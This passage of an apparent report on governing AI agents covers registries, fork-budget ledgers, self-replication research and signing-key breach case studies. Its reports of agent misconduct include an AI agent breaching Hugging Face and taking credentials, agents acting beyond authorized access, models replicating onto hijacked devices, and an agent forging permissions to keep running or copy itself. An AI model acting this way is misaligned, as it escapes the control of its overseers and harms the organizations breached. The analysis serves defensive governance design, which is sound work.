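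A chip licence limits the amount of computing but not the number of agents that share it. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose a scheme for controlling the copies themselves. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would enter each agent in an independent registry and tie it to a legally responsible person or organization. An enforcer called the "legal interlock" would check each of the agent's actions against a machine-readable contract.

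The contract states whether the agent may copy itself and for what purpose, how many copies it may make, whether those copies may make more, and which models and machines they may run on. The enforcer checks each proposed copy against these terms before it is made. If the copy is allowed, the registry adds an entry for it under its parent's, and the copy receives its own credential with permissions no wider than its parent's. The responsible person sets the policy in advance because agents can multiply too quickly for anyone to consider each case, though the contract can still require separate approval for each copy.

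Revoking an agent's credential also revokes those of its registered copies. The parent's enforcer blocks requests from unregistered copies, and banks, airlines and other businesses that use the scheme would refuse to deal with them.

Copies can also overwhelm the people who supervise them. If 1,000 copies each refer one question a day to the same person, that person has 1,000 questions a day to answer. Blycha and colleagues would limit the rate at which the whole group refers questions and suspend further copying when the group exceeds that limit. They would also forbid an agent from answering questions that its own copies refer.

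The scheme is still mostly a design. Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to compare combinations of controls, and they list the threat model and the registry's governance among their open questions. These are large gaps because the authority could refuse registration to any agent in an economy.

### Dividing authority when an agent forks

Keeping each copy within its parent's limits does not limit the total. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified copies. Under a rule that checks each copy separately, both inherit the original limit because neither exceeds it, and together they can spend 200. If the example authority made this mistake with one agent's $100 hourly cap, ten rounds of doubling would produce 1,024 agents that could together spend $102,400 an hour.

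Permissions can combine in a similar way. If one copy may read confidential records and the other may send files outside the company, together they could leak records that neither was allowed to send. Blycha and colleagues set ceilings on totals for the whole group. Zhu and Wang detail how to keep the count.

They use a population ledger, a central record of every version and copy of an agent and of what each may still do. When an agent forks, the copies divide whatever it has left. Let B be the original budget, C everything the agent and its descendants have spent so far, and bᵢ the amount that active copy i may still spend. The ledger accepts a fork only if

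C + Σbᵢ ≤ B.

Suppose the agent has spent 25 of its 100 units. It could split the remaining 75 between two copies, giving 45 to one and 30 to the other. The ledger retires the parent and activates both copies in one indivisible step. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave the parent and its copies all able to spend the same money.

When an earlier version of the agent is restored, it gets a new identity and only the budget its immediate predecessor has left, not its own old budget. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, an agent had spent 90 units before a new version replaced it, and the ledger let the successor spend only 10.

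Revoking an agent also blocks its descendants. Each agent's record lists all its ancestors, and the ledger keeps a permanent list of revoked agents. Before allowing an action, the enforcer checks that none of the agent's ancestors have been revoked. The authority doesn't have to find a copy that has gone offline, because the copy will fail this check the next time it tries to act. This largely solves the problem South raised of promptly cancelling a chain of delegated permissions, but it requires consulting the ledger before every action.

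The same arrangement limits the harm from secret copying. If an agent copies itself without registering the copy and shares its credential, the ledger treats the two as one agent, so they draw on a single balance. An enforcer that checked only signatures would have no balance with which to limit them.

### What the ledger tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. It got all 32 right through each of two software interfaces. They also compared it with four simpler rules. One accepted any agent with a live session, so it allowed every case and scored 14. Another required identical code, so it refused every case and scored 18. A rule that checked each new version against its parent's limits scored 29, missing the case with a duplicated budget and two involving ancestry. Zhu and Wang devised both the cases and the simpler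 rules, so the scores show which errors each rule can make, but not how often those errors would occur in practice.

To test the indivisible step, the researchers killed the process at 16 points during a handover from one version to the next. It recovered to the complete old state 12 times and to the complete new state 4 times, and never left both versions or neither version active. They also connected the prototype to two public systems whose agents can change themselves or create descendants. In each, the ledger activated one new version and blocked a further action by the old one. Neither trial involved a freely evolving population.

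The prototype handles shared permissions crudely, allowing only one active copy to hold any given permission. Two copies could split a budget but could not both send email. This rules out copying an agent to get more of the same work done, which is one of the most common reasons to copy one. The mathematical model, however, allows a counted number of copies to hold the same permission.

Zhu and Wang prove that no fork or rollback can multiply an agent's authority, but the proof rests on ten assumptions. These include that every consequential action passes through an enforcer that checks the ledger, that the ledger records every copy's parent, and that nobody can forge or rewrite its records. The prototype doesn't verify signatures or establish who is calling it, so a real deployment would have to add both checks.

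The ledger therefore becomes a powerful authority itself. Someone who controlled it could restore a spent budget or delete a revocation. Issuing new starting budgets could also do damage, without altering any record, because the running total C restarts from zero with each grant. A separate ceiling limits what the population may hold at any one time, but repeated grants could take total spending far beyond the original 100 units.

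An outage would also disrupt agents sooner than in a scheme with signed permissions. Zhu and Wang's rules block an action when the ledger can't confirm the agent's status, so agents would not have the 30 minutes' grace that the example authority gives them. The ledger would also have to handle more requests. If the example authority's 100,000 agents formed one population and each took one checked action a minute, the ledger would have to process about 1,667 actions a second in strict order, compared with 56 renewals a second for the example authority.

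### Copies on hardware that checks nothing

A licence restricts only the hardware and services that check for it. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. They cite the figure as an advantage because rules for those chips would barely affect other computing, but it also means that almost all chips would run without a licence.

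This mattered less when agents could not copy themselves unaided. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks related to self-replication. They found no credible threat yet, but the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving fast. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes later experiments in which agents broke into vulnerable test machines and started working copies there. The strongest model succeeded in most attempts.

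Those copies still needed powerful hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, investigated for Anthropic whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with only 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to do the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, which is more capable, completed it, as did stronger models.

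The researchers had removed some security steps, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle as *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), so the tests were easier than real conditions. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that self-replication on such devices might follow soon after. They expected replication to be slow, with the number of copies taking days to double. But even at one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about 1,000 in a month, and there would be no central point from which to shut them down.

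AULA has the same limit. Blycha and colleagues say that it can't prevent someone from copying an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, onto hardware outside the scheme. It can, however, restrict what the copy obtains from registered agents and participating businesses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents on the open internet, where the organization that deployed them is increasingly unable to apply the necessary controls.

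Chip licences could still constrain models too large to run on household devices, if the data centres that could run them had licensed chips. Refusing service could stop an unregistered copy from opening a bank account or renting a server. It would do much less against a copy running on hijacked TV boxes, because that copy doesn't have to pay for computing.

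## Estimating the damage from a stolen issuing key

Four questions give a rough estimate of the damage a thief could do with an authority's signing key:

1. What can the key sign? List the agents, actions and amounts that a permission signed with it could cover, including those the authority would never approve.
2. Which enforcers accept it? Find out by testing, because an enforcer may accept a key that its designers never meant it to.
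3. For how long? Count from the first forgery until the last enforcer stops accepting the key.
4. Would anyone notice a forgery? Name the record that would reveal it and whoever checks that record, and say how often they check.

How fast the damage grows depends on what the key can sign and who accepts its signatures. Its duration depends mostly on whether anyone notices the theft, since nobody withdraws a key they believe is safe. The same factors matter when an intruder uses the key without copying it, when a faulty enforcer accepts something it should reject, or when a thief steals a code-signing key, which would let them sign a false update for the enforcers.

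### A $10 million ceiling and when it fails

Suppose a thief forges permissions for the example authority's 100,000 registered agents. Because the enforcers keep one shared tally, forged and genuine purchases count towards the same $100 caps, and together they can't exceed $10 million an hour. If T hours pass between the first forgery and the moment the last enforcer stops accepting the key, then

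loss ≤ $10 million × ⌈T⌉,

where ⌈T⌉ is T rounded up to a whole number. The rounding matters because the thief can spend a whole hour's allowance in the first few minutes. Cutting the response time from 60 minutes to 30 might therefore save nothing.

The ceiling holds only if the thief cannot use the key to change the list of registered agents, the $100 cap or the tally. Otherwise the thief can invent agents or raise the cap. The table shows the effect over six hours.

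| What the enforcers check for themselves | Ceiling per hour | Ceiling over six hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is on their list, the cap is $100 and one tally covers all enforcers | $10 million | $60 million |
| The same, but each of 20 enforcers keeps its own tally | $200 million | $1.2 billion |
| Only the signature, taking the agent's name and cap from the permission | no ceiling | no ceiling |

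With separate tallies, every shop that joins the scheme raises the ceiling by another $10 million an hour.

The 60-minute validity period limits what someone can do with a single stolen permission, but it does not limit T, because a thief with the key can sign a new permission every hour, or sign one that lasts ten years if the enforcers don't reject it. To end the theft, the authority has to get its public key removed from every enforcer. If enforcers refresh their list of keys once an hour, the delay in removing the key could add another $10 million in losses.

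Removing the stolen key also invalidates every genuine permission it signed, so all 100,000 agents stop until the authority issues new permissions. This would take about 30 minutes at the authority's normal pace of 56 signatures a second, or a little over three minutes at 500 a second. An authority without spare capacity would have to choose between stopping every agent for half an hour and leaving the stolen key in use while it moved agents to a new key.

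A thief who took a lot from each agent would probably be easy to notice, because genuine agents would start hitting their caps and their owners would complain. A thief who took only $1 per agent per hour would still make $100,000 an hour, and few owners would see a refusal. The authority could catch either thief by comparing the permissions that enforcers receive with its own record of those it issued, as long as the thief couldn't alter that record.

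Dollar limits don't help estimate the damage when a permission lets an agent read confidential files or copy itself. The auditor has to count records or copies instead, and the system may not keep a running count that could be used to limit either.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. Browsers around the world accepted its certificates for websites, and it also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. In 2011 an intruder used its servers to issue false certificates, and an attacker used one of them to spy on Google users, almost all of them in Iran. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the security company that investigated, gives the sequence:

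| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network segment that holds the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The first false certificates appear |
| 19 July | A routine check finds certificates that don't match DigiNotar's records, and DigiNotar revokes those it knows about |
| 28 August | A customer of an Iranian internet provider posts a browser warning about a false Google certificate |
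| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes that certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust and takes operational control |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar's keys could sign a certificate for any website, whether or not the site was a customer. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and considered the list incomplete. The one for Google covered all its subdomains and was not revoked for 50 days.

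The intruder could use DigiNotar's keys without taking them. DigiNotar kept them in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without revealing the key. Staff had to activate each key with a smartcard, but logs showed that some servers were signing routine lists automatically, so their keys were already active. Anyone who controlled such a server could request signatures. An authority that renews permissions every half hour is exposed in the same way, because its key must be available all day.

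DigiNotar's check for forged certificates had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it immediately found a mismatch. However, they missed the Google certificate, and by the end of July they believed they had contained the intrusion. DigiNotar did not tell the public about it. The warning in August came from Chrome, which ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites.

Fox-IT found that the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers. The servers stored their own logs, and someone had tampered with them, so the logs could not be relied on to show every false certificate. The software could also have produced a false certificate identical to a genuine one except for the public key and its identifier. DigiNotar could no longer tell which certificates to trust, and the standards required it to revoke them all, so its honest customers had to replace theirs too.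 DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, more than three weeks after the state had withdrawn its trust, and the Dutch tax administration kept using some other DigiNotar certificates even longer, with extra precautions.

The best count of victims comes from the requests browsers sent to DigiNotar's server to check whether the Google certificate was still valid. These came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count is rough because several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent these requests.

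DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but it had allowed so many exceptions in the firewall between them that the intruder was able to move from the web servers to the office network and then to the certificate servers.

### Storm-0558, 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and in 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, links the group to China and traces the intrusion to a single stolen signing key.

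Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for its consumer services. The key could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, although an auditor reading the design would have concluded that it could open only consumer mail. Customers had asked for one list of signing keys covering both the consumer and business systems. Microsoft published one but did not properly update its token-checking software to distinguish the two kinds of key.

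The key should also have been retired in March 2021, as Microsoft had planned. But Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after a replacement was linked to a major outage. It had no alarm for old keys. Fear of another outage left Microsoft exposed to theft for two more years, and any authority whose staff are afraid to change keys runs the same risk.

The first known access came on 15 May 2023. State Department staff noticed unusual activity on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, 40 days after the first known access, but did not recognize the misuse of the consumer key until 26 June. The intrusion may have started earlier, because the logs typically went back only 30 days.

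The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the forgeries, because it had paid for a premium log of mailbox access and written its own alerts for it. Few other victims had bought that log. Once the key was invalid, however, Microsoft knew that any further use of it must be a forgery, which helped it trace the group's activity.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the key was stolen, but the answer is still unknown. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It had found no dump containing the key, but didn't publish a correction until March 2024. The Board considered the theft more serious because nobody could explain it. Without an explanation, an issuing authority can't be sure that its next key won't be stolen too.

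The Board recommended practices that could have reduced the damage, each already in use at one or more large cloud companies:

- Separate keys for each customer would have limited what one stolen key could sign.
- Using the same checking software in every service would have made it easier to reject consumer keys wherever they didn't belong.
- Automatic replacement, perhaps monthly, would have ended the key's life years earlier.
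- A database of issued tokens would have exposed any token that Microsoft had not issued. This works only for services that the issuer runs itself.

If the example authority split its agents evenly among 100 customers and gave each customer a separate key, one stolen key could cost at most $100,000 an hour instead of $10 million. The benefit would disappear if all 100 keys were on one server and the thief took them together.

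### The Entra ID flaw, 2025

Organizations use Entra ID to log their staff in to Microsoft's cloud. Each organization has its own account area, called a tenant, and people in one tenant should not be able to control another. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw, CVE-2025-55241, that let them do so. He describes it in *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025).

Microsoft's services used "actor tokens" to call one another on a user's behalf. Entra ID signed each actor token for a particular tenant, and the service attached an unsigned statement of which user it was acting for. An old API for the user directory failed to check that the user belonged to that tenant. Someone with a genuine token from a test tenant could therefore act as any user in another tenant, including an administrator with full control.

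Without stealing a key, an attacker could have taken over almost any tenant in the world, much as a stolen key would have allowed. Each token worked for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it sooner. Guest accounts, which let staff of one organization into another's tenant, would have helped an attacker find further victims. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have collected, within minutes, the information needed to compromise most tenants.

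The one barrier was probably that Microsoft's separate national clouds sign tokens with their own keys, so a token from the public cloud should not have worked there. Mollema had no access to a national cloud and could not test this.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. On 6 August, Microsoft also restricted who could obtain the tokens. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw a severity of 10, the highest possible.

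Tom Gallagher, head of engineering at Microsoft's security response centre, told the technology news site The Stack that the company had changed the faulty checking code across its cloud. Microsoft says it found no evidence of abuse, and Mollema notes that it relied on its internal monitoring. Customers can't fully confirm the finding, because issuing the tokens and using them to read the directory left no record in the victim's tenant. Changes usually did leave a record, but most would have looked like an administrator's ordinary work. The finding is therefore good evidence against large-scale tampering, but weaker evidence that nobody quietly read a directory.

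### The Salesloft Drift tokens, 2025

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Customers could connect it to their other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection, so it held credentials for hundreds of companies.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token for the application. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected. They included two large security companies,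 Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, according to RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments*.

The intruders stole Drift's tokens but not the key that signs them, so they could reach only what customers had connected to Drift. Revoking the tokens worked because the intruders couldn't sign replacements. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the thefts, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found no flaw in Salesforce itself. The intruders also used Drift's tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts, but they could not reach other accounts at the same companies.

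Revoking Drift's tokens did not end the danger, because the intruders had searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which the revocation did not affect. A damage estimate therefore has to include any credentials a thief could find in the data that a stolen permission gives access to, and whatever those credentials give access to.

This made prompt warnings important. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention stolen tokens, Krebs on Security (2025) reported. Google described the thefts publicly on 26 August. Two days later it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, not only those for Salesforce. A customer who read only the first notice could have replaced the token and left a stolen password in use for another week.

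### Agents that take credentials

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had made them less likely to refuse such work for the test.

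Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* reports that the agent reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or software. OpenAI said the models seemed to be trying to solve the test, not to cause wider harm. Later that month, OpenAI said the agent had also breached other services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*).

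Agents have also exceeded their authority without breaking out of their test environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. They could do this because the environment gave them more access than the task required.

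These tests show that agents can find and take credentials nobody meant them to have, so the authority's list of possible thieves should include the agents it governs. Because the tests measured hacking skill, they don't show how often an agent booking flights would try to steal a key. If the chance that any one agent would try in a given year were one in a million, an invented figure, 100,000 agents acting independently would give about a 10% chance of at least one attempt that year. Agents built on the same model might also fail together, so attempts could come in bursts.

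For reusable credentials, Bhushan recommends a trusted gateway much like the custodians described earlier. The authority's signing key needs stricter separation. Agents that depend on the authority's permissions should not run on or administer the machines that can use the key, or be able to change those machines' software without review. This also applies to the coding agents that the authority's own engineers use, which may be easier to overlook than customers' agents.

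An agent that stole the key might also have different goals from a human thief. It could sign itself permission to keep running or to copy itself, and a spending limit would not prevent either.

### Applying the cases to agent authorities

None of these incidents involved an authority that governs AI agents, but the same checking faults could easily occur in one. Exchange Online accepted a key meant for another system, and Microsoft's old directory interface accepted a token meant for another tenant. An auditor can test for both faults by presenting permissions that should fail, such as one signed with a retired key or one issued for a different customer. The auditor should test every enforcer, since they may run different software.

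Outsiders played a large part in detection. An internet user exposed the false Google certificate, a customer discovered the forged Microsoft tokens and an independent researcher found the Entra ID flaw. Owners of agents could help in the same way if they received a list of every permission used in their agents' names. But agents invented by an attacker have no owners to notice them, so someone has to find them by comparing the permissions in use with the authority's records. Outsiders could make this comparison too if there were a transparency log, which is a public, append-only record of everything the authority has signed.

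The cases also show how long a thief might go undetected. The false Google certificate went unrevoked for 50 days, and Storm-0558 had at least 40. At $1 per agent per hour, a thief at the example authority would take $120 million in 50 days or $96 million in 40. These durations may be too long for payment fraud, because spies have more reason to stay hidden than people stealing money. We can't tell from four well-known incidents how often an authority loses control of its key.

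The keys of DigiNotar, a certificate authority, worked for every website, whereas an agent authority's key should work only at enforcers that trust it. But a forged permission takes effect as soon as an enforcer accepts it, while a forged website certificate is of little use until the attacker can redirect or intercept someone's traffic, as happened to the users in Iran.

An authority for agents could also be harder to replace than DigiNotar was. Websites that had used DigiNotar could buy certificates elsewhere, and the Dutch government had other suppliers. If the law or the hardware design allows only one authority for agents, removing its key would stop every agent, so officials might be tempted to leave a compromised key in use. Recovery would be slower still with Petrie's licensed chips, because T would last until every owner had installed the firmware update that replaces the key.

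## Protecting the signing key

A software company signs each program it releases with a private key, and a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to the company. Windows and macOS check the signature when someone installs or opens the program, and they treat a valid one as evidence that the program is genuine. A licensed chip similarly runs whenever it finds a valid signature on its licence.

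Criminals have been signing malware since at least 2003, so there is much more evidence about lost keys from code signing than from agent authorities. The comparison isn't exact, because Windows often lets a user run an unsigned program after a warning, whereas an enforcer should refuse an unsigned permission outright. So while a stolen code-signing key makes malware more believable, an authority's stolen key lets a thief do things that would otherwise be impossible.

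### Stolen keys from Stuxnet to OpenAI

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) suggests that the thieves probably broke into the companies' networks and reached machines that stored the keys. One key belonged to Realtek, which had used it to sign legitimate programs before and after the date of the worm's signature. The certificate authority revoked Realtek's certificate effective from that date, which also invalidated the legitimate programs Realtek had signed later.

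Thieves stole keys from the chip designer Nvidia in 2022 and used them to sign malware, according to *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Smaller companies can make theft easy. One publisher told Kim and colleagues that all its developers could access the machines that stored its signing keys.

OpenAI replaced its signing keys twice in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes the first case. On 31 March, an automated job that signed the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a programming library. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers had hijacked the account of the library's maintainer, and that Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group. The job had access to the certificate used to sign ChatGPT Desktop, Codex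 and other apps. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

OpenAI waited until 8 May to revoke the old certificate because revoking it could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. It could wait because Apple separately approves Mac apps, a process called notarization, and new apps signed with the old certificate could no longer be notarized. By default, macOS would block a forged app that had not been notarized. An authority whose enforcers check only one signature would have no second check like this.

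The second attack came in May, before OpenAI had finished strengthening its defences. Malware that spread through TanStack, another programming library, infected two employees' devices and copied some credentials from the company's code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the repositories contained signing certificates. It describes the keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as "impacted", but does not say whether the malware copied them. OpenAI replaced the keys and gave Mac users until 12 June to update. It found no malicious software signed with its certificates in either case.

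### Signing malware without stealing a key

An intruder doesn't need to steal a signing key if its owner unknowingly signs the malware. Induc, a virus found in 2009, infected the computers of developers who wrote in the Delphi language. It inserted malicious code into files that the Delphi compiler used, so the compiler built the virus into the developers' programs. Publishers then signed and shipped these programs as usual.

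Kim and colleagues found Induc on 93,016 machines, of which only 180 belonged to Delphi developers. Every signature was genuine and no key had left its owner's possession, so better key storage would not have helped.

An agent authority could fail in the same way. Suppose an intruder changes the software that prepares permissions so that it writes a cap of $10,000 instead of $100. The authority would sign the altered permissions like any others. Only a separate check, before signing or at the enforcers, would catch the change.

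### Measuring the thefts

To find out how common signed malware was, Kim and colleagues started with about 70 million files that had triggered Symantec's antivirus software on customers' computers. About one in 67 was signed. Removing adware and files with incomplete records left 153,853 signed files. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it and few of those products labelled it as merely unwanted software. This strict test left 325 files, of which 189 had correct signatures from 111 certificates.

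The researchers then looked at what else each certificate had signed. Someone who gets a certificate under a false name has little reason to sign legitimate programs with it, so if a certificate was found on both legitimate programs and malware, its key had probably been stolen. By this test, 72 of the 111 certificates had stolen keys. Another three belonged to publishers infected with Induc, and criminals had obtained 27 by impersonating real companies or using shell companies. The test can miss thefts, because nobody can collect every legitimate program a certificate has signed. The eight publishers who replied to the researchers all confirmed that the certificates were theirs, and five had not known about the abuse.

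Many of the other 136 malware files carried a signature copied from a different program. Any proper check would reject such a signature as invalid. But when the researchers copied old signatures onto known ransomware, 34 antivirus products failed to detect at least some of the altered files. An auditor should test an authority's enforcers the same way, because protecting the key doesn't help if an enforcer accepts a signature that belongs to another document.

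Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. Expiry didn't solve the problem, because Windows continues to accept a program after its certificate expires if the publisher attached a trusted timestamp proving that they signed it while the certificate was valid. This keeps old malware working along with old software. Kim and colleagues estimated that 80% of the abused certificates remained a threat more than 5.6 years after they were first used to sign malware.

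In a follow-up, *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) measured how long revocation took. They collected 145,582 code-signing certificates and used them to find 215 revocation lists, which they checked every day for about five months in 2017. For 254 of the newly revoked certificates, they could compare the revocation date with the date signed malware first appeared. The median delay was 38 days, but a minority of very long delays, up to 1,553 days, raised the average to 171.4 days. These figures exclude certificates that nobody revoked.

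They also estimated how many abused certificates nobody had noticed, using a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one observer finds n₁ certificates, another finds n₂ and p appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / p.

If one list had 100 certificates, the other had 80, and 40 appeared on both, the estimated total would be 200. Symantec's data and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, together covered about 36.5% of the estimated total. The real share was probably lower, because security companies exchange samples, which increases the overlap between their lists and lowers the estimate.

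Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement on a much larger scale, with 3.2 million signed malicious files, most of them signed after 2017.

| | Kim and colleagues, 2017 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates that signed malware | 111 | 11,797 |
| Share of these revoked | 24.3% | 17.6% |
| Revocations dated too late to cover all the malware | 7 of 27 | 322 of 1,354 |

The 2026 study required only three antivirus products to flag a file, so the first row doesn't show a hundredfold increase in abuse. The figures also don't show much improvement in revocation. Zhao and colleagues classified 284 certificates as having stolen keys, but the true number could be much higher, because they relied mainly on the reasons certificate authorities gave for revocation, and most abused certificates had no stated reason. Malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of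 66 days, compared with 25 days for malware signed under a stolen company identity.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some certificates can no longer be revoked. A certificate authority has to sign its revocation notices, and Windows by default expects it to use the same intermediate key that signed the certificate. Once the certificate for that key expires, the authority may have to destroy the key. Of 9,725 abused certificates that nobody had revoked, 3,789 appeared to be in this position or a similar one. The researchers call these "ghost certificates". An authority for agents can avoid this problem by making every permission expire before the key that could revoke it.

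### Offline root keys

An authority can keep its most important key, the root, on a computer with no network connection. Staff use the root only to sign certificates for working keys, which sign the everyday permissions. Suppose the example authority certifies a new working key each week and its enforcers store only the root's public key. If someone steals the working key, staff can certify a replacement the same day, and the enforcers will accept it without a software update.

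The thief's copy of the key still works until its certificate expires or the enforcers receive notice that the authority has revoked it. At up to $10 million an hour, a week could cost $1.68 billion, so although an offline root makes recovery easier, the authority still needs to revoke the certificate quickly.

Isolating the root key would not have prevented the thefts from Realtek or Nvidia, because the stolen keys were the ones those companies used to sign software. It might have helped DigiNotar, where the intruder controlled every certificate server. With its root key out of the intruder's reach, DigiNotar could at least have certified new working keys, though browsers might not have trusted the company again.

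The offline computer will sign whatever staff bring to it, so they need to check each request on a separate machine. Requiring several people to take part in signing would make it harder for one of them to misuse the root key. Chip makers should keep their firmware keys offline too.

### Hardware modules and what they will sign

If Realtek had kept its key in a hardware security module, as DigiNotar did, the thieves could not have taken the key. A module would also have protected the publisher whose developers all had access to its key storage.

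But a module signs whatever an intruder with access submits, and the intruder at DigiNotar used keys in a module this way. A module usually receives only a hash, so it cannot distinguish a genuine program from malware, or a $100 cap from a $10,000 one. Even if Realtek's key had been in a module, the intruders might still have signed their driver from inside the company's network. A module would not have stopped Induc either.

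The module still has an important benefit, because an intruder can sign only until the owner shuts them out. Someone with a copy of the key can keep signing for as long as enforcers accept that key. If the example authority's enforcers rejected any permission valid for more than 60 minutes, the last forgery would expire within an hour of the intruder losing access to the module.

Limiting the number of signatures per hour can reduce the damage in the meantime. The example authority signs about 200,000 renewals an hour. With a quota of 220,000, an intruder could add only 20,000 forgeries an hour without displacing genuine renewals. If the enforcers also applied the $100 cap, those forgeries could cost at most $2 million an hour instead of $10 million. But the quota would also slow recovery from an outage, when many agents need new permissions at once.

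Since 1 June 2023, publishers have had to keep publicly trusted code-signing keys in a hardware module certified to at least one of two security standards, FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or Common Criteria EAL 4+. The CA/Browser Forum (2022), a voluntary body of certificate authorities and software makers, had voted to postpone the rule until that date. Publishers can own the module, rent one in the cloud or use a signing service. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) applies to certificate authorities, which pass the storage rule on to publishers by contract.

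Certificate authorities also have to verify how publishers store their keys. They may accept an audit, including one by the publisher's own staff. A module can provide stronger proof by signing a statement that it generated the key and will not export it. Anyone auditing an authority for agents should ask for this statement.

A publisher can follow the storage rule and still leave the login for a cloud module in a code repository. A thief who finds that login can request signatures without seeing the key. Signing services must therefore require more than a password, and nobody may browse the web on the systems that host them.

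### Narrow keys and short lifetimes

Giving each key a narrow purpose limits what a thief can sign and makes revocation less disruptive. At a CA/Browser Forum meeting in March 2026, a Microsoft representative pointed out that one code-signing certificate may cover millions of pieces of software, so revoking it can have wide effects. A participant suggested limiting certificates to particular applications, according to CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-12 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2026). The Microsoft representative was open to the idea but wanted to know how customers use code signing in practice.

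Separate certificates and signing jobs for each Mac app could have confined OpenAI's Axios problem to the apps whose jobs ran the malicious package. An agent authority could likewise use one key for chip licences, another for spending approvals and a third for revocation notices. Enforcers must also check that each key is used only for its assigned purpose, which Exchange Online failed to do in the Storm-0558 intrusion. Browsers do make this check and treat code-signing certificates as invalid on websites, where Kim and colleagues found 122 of them.

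Short certificate lifetimes limit how long a stolen key can produce new signatures. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum life of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, effective 1 March 2026. However, the signature on malware timestamped before the certificate expires can remain valid afterward. The change may also do little against criminals who obtain certificates under false names. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of the certificates they classified as obtained this way already lasted only about a year, compared with 29% of those on legitimate software.

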